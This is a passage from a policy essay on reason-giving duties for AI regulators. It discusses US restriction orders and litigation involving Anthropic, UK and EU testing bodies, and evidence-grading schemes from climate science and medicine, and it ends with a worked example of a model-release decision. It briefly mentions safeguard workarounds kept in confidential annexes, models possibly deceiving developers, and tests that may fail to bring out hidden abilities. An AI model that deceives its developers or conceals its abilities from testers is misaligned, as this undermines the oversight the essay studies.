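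Officials may substitute a number for expert judgment even when they have no duty to publish reasons. The order could have let the NSA's experts judge models however they liked, but it uses a benchmark with a threshold. Officials may want a number because it is quick, treats companies alike or is easy to defend to their superiors. The director still makes the final determination, and the threshold decides only which models qualify for early review, not which ones the government restricts. Even so, critics of reason-giving duties cannot assume that officials would rely on expert judgment if nobody asked them to explain their decisions.

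### Whether informal control avoids the duties of a formal system

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that these arrangements amount to a licensing system in disguise. It considers formal approval of the kind used for medicines deeply flawed and open to political abuse. But it thinks a system created by Congress would at least require published reasoning and allow criticism and appeal, whereas nobody can trace or dispute an informal one. It says companies now know that the government can punish them but not what would make a model safe enough to release.

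Cato overstates its case in places. It describes the evidence behind the June order as verbal, with no report of an expert evaluation, but Kessler later told Congress that the government had made its own assessment. Legion's lawsuit showed that the order could be challenged, though such a challenge would be very hard to win. Officials in a formal system might not have to explain their decisions fully either, since Congress could exempt the system from ordinary review, as it did with export controls.

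Its main point still holds after these corrections. The government had three tools: a request, a voluntary review and a licence requirement sent by private letter. None of them obliged it to tell the public why it had acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to single companies instead of rules for everyone. When a Republican asked about rulemaking, Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. That is a fair reply if rules would be out of date before they took effect, but the government could publish a short explanation of an order without making a regulation.

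### The supply-chain designation

A judge has examined the government's reasons in one of these disputes, which concerned military contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats. Anthropic sued on 9 March. In its complaint, copied on the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), the company calls the designation unlawful punishment for protected speech. It also says Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. If so, the department trusted the company with classified work until they disagreed about how the model could be used.

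On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. She found that it was probably retaliation and the department had probably acted arbitrarily. In its own records, the department had cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". She also reasoned that if officials were worried about depending on Claude, they could stop using it. Her reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's complaint in *State Farm* that the agency had ignored the obvious alternative.

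A challenge to a parallel designation under a different statute went to the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges did not decide at that stage whether the department's reasons were adequate. They gave more weight to leaving the military free to choose its suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Both cases were still under way in late June, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

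Judge Lin's ruling was preliminary, and it addressed whether the department had followed the statute, not how dangerous Claude was. She could compare the department's reasons with the purpose of its power only because officials had written those reasons down. Nobody has been able to make that comparison for the export control order, although an official's remark about "recklessness" suggests that the company's attitude played a part there too. The ruling could encourage officials to record their reasons less candidly. A careful lawyer would now advise them to leave the press out of the file, and the next judge would see a cleaner record even if the decision were the same.

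### Europe's first steps and Britain's testers

The European Commission must give exact grounds for any restriction, but it does not appear to have issued a reasoned decision restricting a model yet. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026. It made its first requests for information that month and has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. These inquiries do not show what officials have concluded.

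Britain separates testing AI models from making decisions about them. When the government introduced what is now the AI Security Institute in a 2023 paper, it said the institute was not a regulator. The institute does not certify models as safe, but tests them in cooperation with developers and publishes findings, such as those on Mythos Preview's network attacks. This weakens the broadest argument for American secrecy, because the institute described a dangerous ability without giving attackers instructions. The example is less relevant to a newly discovered way round a safeguard, because the company needs time to fix the flaw.

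The institute can report an ambiguous result without having to defend a ban based on it, so it has less reason than a regulator to prefer evidence that would survive a lawsuit. It may still favour results that are easy to chart, and because it depends on companies for early access to their models, it could soften its criticism of them. Nobody has to act on its findings or explain a decision not to. If British ministers allowed a model that the institute's testers considered dangerous, the public might see the test results without learning why the ministers discounted them.

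### Why these cases cannot measure the effect of a duty

The American cases show some of the problems with leaving decisions unexplained. Other developers could not tell whether a similar finding would block their own models, because nobody had said what the finding was or how serious it had to be. The five senators feared that this unpredictability would push customers towards Chinese and other foreign models. Secrecy also let Anthropic shape much of the public argument. It published its account on the day of the order, while the government's version came mostly from anonymous officials. Companies do not always describe a regulator's concerns fairly, as drug companies' press releases about FDA rejections showed.

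But none of this shows what a duty to give reasons would have changed. If Lutnick had had to publish his reasons on 12 June, he might have dropped the order, as contracting officials dropped many of their uncompeted awards. He might have narrowed it to allow access for vetted users, as he did two weeks later. Or he might have issued the same order and cited a failure rate from a quick test, which would have made the order look more rigorous without making it better informed. Whether each of these would have been an improvement depends on how dangerous Fable 5 was before the repair, and the public has only rival accounts of that. The absence of a known disaster does not settle the question, because the models were unavailable for most of that time.

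The cases also lack a comparison group. The same administration made all the American decisions, most of them involved one company that was already suing it, and officials were working fast on a security problem. Any of these could explain both the thin reasons and any mistakes. Officials also chose which legal power to use, so those who expected trouble justifying an order may have been more likely to choose a power that required little justification.

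A better test may become possible if the government releases its assessments, as the Federal Reserve released its transcripts. Researchers could then compare what CAISI and the NSA found in June with what Lutnick wrote and what officials told reporters, to see whether the evidence supported the order and which reasons officials left out. To measure the effect of a duty to give reasons, they would also need similar decisions from an authority that had such a duty, most likely the European Commission.

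## Ways to write the duty so that weak evidence is not favoured

Lawmakers who want an AI regulator to give reasons must decide what a statement of reasons has to contain. Officials will find it harder to justify a decision with a test score alone if they must also explain how good the evidence was, what assumptions it relied on and who disagreed. Climate scientists, doctors and food safety officials have worked under similar rules, but nobody has tested them on an AI regulator. For some versions of the duty, the only evidence is that something similar works tolerably elsewhere.

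### Stating confidence and evidence quality separately

"The risk is low" can mean that good evidence points to a low risk, or that there is little evidence and none of it is alarming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to distinguish the two. They use fixed terms for probability, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. They also state their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how much scientists agree. When nobody understands a process well enough to measure it, they describe the evidence and the agreement without giving a confidence level. An AI regulator could likewise write that there was little evidence about whether a model would deceive its developers, and that experts disagreed, without inventing a percentage.

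Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE, which rates the quality of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then adjust the rating, for example by lowering it if the studies measured a stand-in for the outcome that matters. This would lower the rating of most capability evaluations, because a simulated attack is a stand-in for a real one.

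Under GRADE, a strong recommendation normally needs good evidence, but there are five exceptions, including one for uncertain benefits and potentially catastrophic harm. For example, European cardiologists strongly advised against combining two kinds of anti-clotting drug in patients with chronic arterial disease, although the evidence of serious bleeding was low quality. A regulator with a similar rule could restrict a model on weak evidence, provided it admitted the weakness and named the exception.

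The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on risks in food, goes further than GRADE in asking for numbers. Under its 2018 guidance, scientists express overall uncertainty as a probability or a range wherever they can, and describe in words any uncertainty they could not include. Other officials then decide how cautious to be. Separating these tasks makes it harder to present a policy choice as a scientific finding, as the EPA did with ozone.

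Experts do not use these scales very consistently. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists writing for the IPCC. About 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very often, compared with 50% of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, however. The scientists' numerical ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely" only partly matched the official ones. They also gave wider ranges when a term came with medium confidence than with high confidence, blending two scales that are supposed to be separate.

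In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers used GRADE to rate the quality of three bodies of medical research. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.44 in one case and 0.18 in another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The GRADE group's own study, *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), found moderate agreement between individual raters after two training exercises. AI testers would have less shared training than medical reviewers, so a regulator should have at least two people rate the evidence independently and publish both ratings if they differ.

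Separate scales for the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation expose overconfident decisions, though they do not prevent them. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined American guidelines on heart disease and cancer and found 354 strong recommendations that rested on low-quality evidence. Only 66 of them fitted one of GRADE's five exceptions. Panels that described their method as expert consensus were more likely to make strong recommendations on low-quality evidence than panels that described it as evidence-based. This is a reason for caution about giving expert judgment more room in regulation, because experts who agree with each other can easily overstate their case. The researchers could count these recommendations only because the panels had graded both the evidence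 and the recommendations.

Strong recommendations are more likely to have low-certainty evidence behind them in emergencies. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of one country's national guidelines, found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations were based on low-certainty evidence, very low-certainty evidence or no studies. This was true of every strong recommendation in five of the guidelines, three of which dealt with emergencies.

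### How readers react to admitted uncertainty

Officials may resist these scales for fear of losing public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and some also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each group's average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

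| What people read | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range barely affected trust, while the vague warning clearly reduced trust in the figure. The warning also slightly reduced trust in the writers, but not when the researchers repeated the experiment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same for ranges around COVID-19 statistics, based on a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Trust in the number may have fallen slightly, and trust in the source did not change.

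Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. But most of the studies used fictitious communicators, and people may react differently to a real regulator they already dislike. An average near zero could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that admitting uncertainty would make people trust a statement less when the evidence supported what they already believed. If so, a regulator that hedged about a danger would annoy a cautious public but not the company's supporters.

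Labelling evidence as poor reduces trust in it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans a graphic about eye protection and COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, by a quarter of a standard deviation, and thought eye protection less effective. This response is sensible, but it gives officials a motive to rate their evidence generously. The duty could reduce that motive by requiring someone outside the decision, such as the EU's scientific panel, to assign the rating.

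Admitting uncertainty early can also help a regulator keep trust when the facts change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues report an online experiment with 800 people in which a fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine did not cause heart inflammation, and later announced that it did. The authority lost less trust if it had mentioned uncertainty the first time. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for a government representative who gave bad news about a vaccine's effectiveness. These results matter for an AI regulator because it will often have to reverse itself.

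### Listing assumptions and what would change the decision

Confidence labels do not show which step in an argument is weak. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a Validity Case, a document in which an institution must answer seven questions. It must state the claim it relies on, whether its observations measure that claim, what could undermine the inference, and why the evidence applies to the setting in question. It must also explain how much reliance the evidence justifies, who answers challenges, and what events would reopen the matter.

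Mukundan and colleagues designed the Validity Case for claims about people, such as an employer's claim that an applicant is lazy because software predicts they would soon leave the job. A regulator that infers safety from a low score makes a similar leap, so the Validity Case's questions transfer fairly well, but nobody has used them for this purpose. Mukundan and colleagues accept that the proposal still needs testing even for claims about people.

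Part of their argument applies to failed attack tests. Let *o* be the recorded results and *z* the hidden ability that produced them. Any theory about the hidden ability assigns probabilities *q*(*z* | *o*), so the joint probability of the results and the ability is *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*). Summing this over every *z* gives *p*(*o*) whichever theory is chosen, so no number of results can show which theory is right. If a model fails 50 times, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Another 5,000 attempts with the same prompts would narrow the estimate of the model's success rate under those prompts, but they would not separate the two explanations. Testers would need a different kind of evidence, such as whether the ability appears after extra training on the task.

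Under the Validity Case, the assessor's finding determines what happens next. If the claim has no clear meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution can collect more, hold off, or narrow the use, which for a model could mean limiting access to vetted customers. If the evidence supports a limited use, only that use goes ahead. If a key assumption fails, the institution suspends its reliance on the claim and reviews past decisions.

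Safety cases already provide a format for this information. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer state the conditions under which its case holds and how confident it is in each claim. They start from the presumption that the system is unsafe. If users improve the system by more than the developer allowed for, the developer must write a new case. Some of the same researchers later published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should also explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A regulator could give its own reasons under the same two headings and add which of the developer's assumptions it doubts most.

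The regulator must also define what its reasons cover. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug regulator approves an identifiable molecule, whereas it is hard to say where one AI product ends and another begins. A statement of reasons should therefore name the version, safeguards and tools that the testers examined, so that a company cannot rely on it after adding something new.

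Listing assumptions becomes burdensome if the law demands proof of each one, and a demand as strict as Barnett and Thiergart's could amount to a ban. A long template also has drawbacks. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific rules for developers go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles are harder to enforce. They recommend starting with principles and becoming more specific as knowledge improves. For the regulator's own duty, that would mean a statute requiring officials to state their main assumptions and what would change their minds, with the details in guidance that the regulator can revise.

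### Explaining decisions not to act

The contracting evidence suggests that officials who must explain only restrictions will impose fewer of them. The remedy is to require reasons for inaction too. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows how courts can enforce such a duty. Campaign groups had asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and it refused, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the agency had to explain its refusal in terms of the statute. If the science was too uncertain to judge whether the gases contributed to climate change, the agency had to say so. In 2009, under a new president, the EPA found that the gases endangered the public.

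In that case a formal petition triggered the duty. An AI model usually goes on sale without anyone asking a regulator, so there may be no decision to explain. The law would have to create one, for example by requiring a short public statement within 30 days whenever the EU's scientific panel issues an alert or the regulator's own testers recommend a restriction in writing. If the regulator rejects an alert, the statement should answer the panel's main argument.

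A broader trigger for the duty would overwhelm a small office, and rivals could use it to harass each other with complaints. With a narrow trigger, managers could avoid the duty by discouraging testers from putting recommendations in writing. This would be harder if testers had to file a recommendation for every model they examine, even when they recommend no action.

### Recording dissent and expert judgment

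Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a decision can file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews and a senior manager must answer. An AI regulator could require managers to answer each tester's objection in writing before releasing a decision.

Testers who cannot explain a worry step by step can still say how likely they think the harm is. The food safety authority has published methods for getting probabilities from experts, who typically give their estimates separately before discussing them so that the most senior person does not sway the rest. A regulator could report, for example, that two of six testers put the chance of a serious attack above 10%. Outsiders could understand that statement even though they could not check the instinct behind it. Because readers may mistake the number for a measurement, as happened with OSHA's estimates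 of cancer risk, the regulator should describe it as a judgment and give the range of estimates.

Readers may not like to see experts disagree. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, while reporting disagreement among scientists made people's attitudes slightly less favourable. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also describes evidence that people trust a source less when experts contradict each other than when they all agree that the matter is uncertain. These effects are small, and Ortiz and Rodrigo's work on the Federal Reserve suggests that recorded disagreement is informative. A regulator could soften the effect by stating what its experts agreed on before reporting where they disagreed.

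Publishing testers' names is riskier, because Prat's theory predicts that testers would then protect their reputations. The regulator could publish the numbers and arguments immediately and the names several years later, or never.

### A confidential annex, and orders that expire

A duty could require a public summary and a confidential annex, which would keep a technique like the Fable 5 workaround secret without hiding everything else. The summary would give the kind of harm, the quality of the evidence, the alternatives officials considered and the condition for lifting the order. The annex would contain prompts, logs and classified reports, and a court or an expert panel could read it.

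British courts already hear some national security cases this way. Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers, see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but normally cannot discuss it with that party afterwards. The excluded party may therefore be unable to supply a fact that would rebut the evidence. This would matter less in an AI case than in most others, because the company usually knows its model better than the government does and could often be shown the technique itself. Cases that rely on reports about foreign spies would be harder.

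A regulator could also put its real reasons in the annex and be as selective about its own file as drug companies were about the FDA's letters. The panel that reads the annex should have to either certify that the summary describes it fairly or publish an objection.

Urgent orders need a separate rule because a good explanation takes time to write. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but they must state why the harm could not wait, and the order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. OSHA can impose an emergency safety standard at once but has six months to replace it with a permanent one.

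If Lutnick's order of 12 June had carried a 14-day limit, it would have expired on 26 June, the day he let approved organisations back into Mythos 5. He would then have had to explain why Fable 5 stayed blocked. The main risk of such a limit is that officials keep renewing an order with the same two-sentence explanation. A cap on renewals would prevent this, but it could force officials to lift a justified order before testers had finished. A short deadline favours quick benchmarks over slow probing, so the first renewal should require officials only to describe the danger and the work still under way.

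### Checking the regulator's predictions

A published reason usually contains a prediction, such as that a safeguard will hold. Officials could state these predictions explicitly, with a probability and a date, and have somebody else check their accuracy afterwards. This would give officials a reason to prefer the evidence that predicts best, whether it is a numerical score or a tester's judgment. Over time, it would also give researchers an independent measure of how informative each kind of evidence was, which they currently lack.

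This is harder for AI than for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators know most of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and that the harms are usually frequent enough to count. They argue that the harms from advanced AI are much less well defined. A regulator could still score predictions about intermediate events, such as whether a rival's model reaches the same score within six months.

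The scores would take years to become informative. Suppose an official gives each of 20 events a 10% chance and two of them happen, as a well-calibrated official should expect. If the true chance of each event had been 25%, two or fewer would still have happened about 9% of the time. A regulator that made only a few major decisions a year would need to record several predictions for each one, and should not reward or punish staff based on a single year's scores.

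Predictions about blocked models are harder to score than predictions about released ones. Officials could keep testing a blocked model privately for several months, or compare it with a similar model that another company released. Neither method shows what criminals would have done with the blocked model, so the scores will always be better evidence about releases than about restrictions.

### Long explanations that are cheap to write

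Several of these designs require more text, but Stephenson's theory implies that a long record is a weaker signal now that language models can draft one in seconds. Mukundan and colleagues also caution that more documentation is not evidence of better decisions.

Drafting can also change the content. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a medical summary that turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". They cite a study of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of the summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023, contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. Current models are much better, but this kind of error still matters when a regulator drafts its reasons. A draft that turned "two testers were worried but could not say why" into "testers identified no specific risk" would read well but remove the judgment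 that the duty was meant to protect.

A regulator could limit the public statement to two pages and require the responsible official to write the paragraph linking the evidence to the decision before anyone drafts the rest. Given Liu and Li's worry about AI drafts, that paragraph would at least show what the official thought without help. Courts should look at the hours of testing and the predictions that somebody will score, because these parts of a statement still take effort.

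### One decision explained in two ways

Suppose a company wants to put an invented model, Heron 2, on general sale. The regulator can refuse if the risk is unreasonable. Testers ran 12 simulated network attacks five times each, and the model failed every time. Four specialists then worked with the model for 300 hours, and two of them came away worried. A weak statement of reasons might read:

> The Authority permits the general release of Heron 2.
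> Testers gave the model 60 attempts at simulated network attacks, and it completed none.
> This 0% success rate is below the Authority's 10% threshold.
> The Authority also considered expert advice.
> It concludes that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk.

Every line is true, and a deferential judge might well accept it. A better statement could lead to a different decision:

> The Authority refuses general release of Heron 2 for now but permits access for vetted security firms until 1 June. The decision covers only the version tested in January, with its present safeguards. The model failed all 60 attempts at simulated attacks. This is consistent with a true success rate of up to 5% if the attempts were independent, and up to 22% if success depended mainly on the task. We rate this evidence as low quality because testers had only three days to improve their prompts and gave the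 model no extra training. Four specialists separately estimated the chance that general release would lead to a serious attack by unskilled criminals within six months, at 2%, 5%, 20% and 30%. The two higher estimates came from specialists who saw the model finish an attack after a person corrected one mistake, though they could not say how often an unskilled user would notice such a mistake. We gave their observations more weight than the test result. We treat a wrongful release as about ten times as harmful as a needless delay. We considered general release with closer monitoring, but monitoring might detect an attack only after it had succeeded. Two of our five board members disagreed with the decision because similar models are already on sale. We will permit general release if people without security training cannot complete the attacks with the model's help. We think it 70% likely that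 outside researchers will get round the safeguards by 1 June, and will report whether they did. The scientific panel has read the prompts and logs in a confidential annex and considers this a fair summary. The restriction ends on 1 June unless we publish new reasons.

The better statement is still only about a page long. Most of the extra work is collecting four separate estimates and getting the panel to read the annex, and a team in a hurry might collect the estimates but skip the annex. The statement also gives the company more to attack. The company could argue that similar models make the danger no greater, or that four guesses are a poor basis for refusing a product. But if somebody later showed that the simulated attacks were faulty, the refusal would still stand, because the regulator had already given the score little weight.

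The company would probably do best to challenge the sentence about harm. If a wrongful release is ten times as harmful as a needless delay, refusing is the better choice whenever the chance of a serious attack exceeds one in 11, or about 9%. The specialists' average estimate is 14%, which supports refusal. If the ratio were five to one, the cut-off would be one in six, or about 17%, and the same evidence would support release. The 10% threshold in the weak statement also contains a judgment of this kind, but readers can't identify or dispute it.
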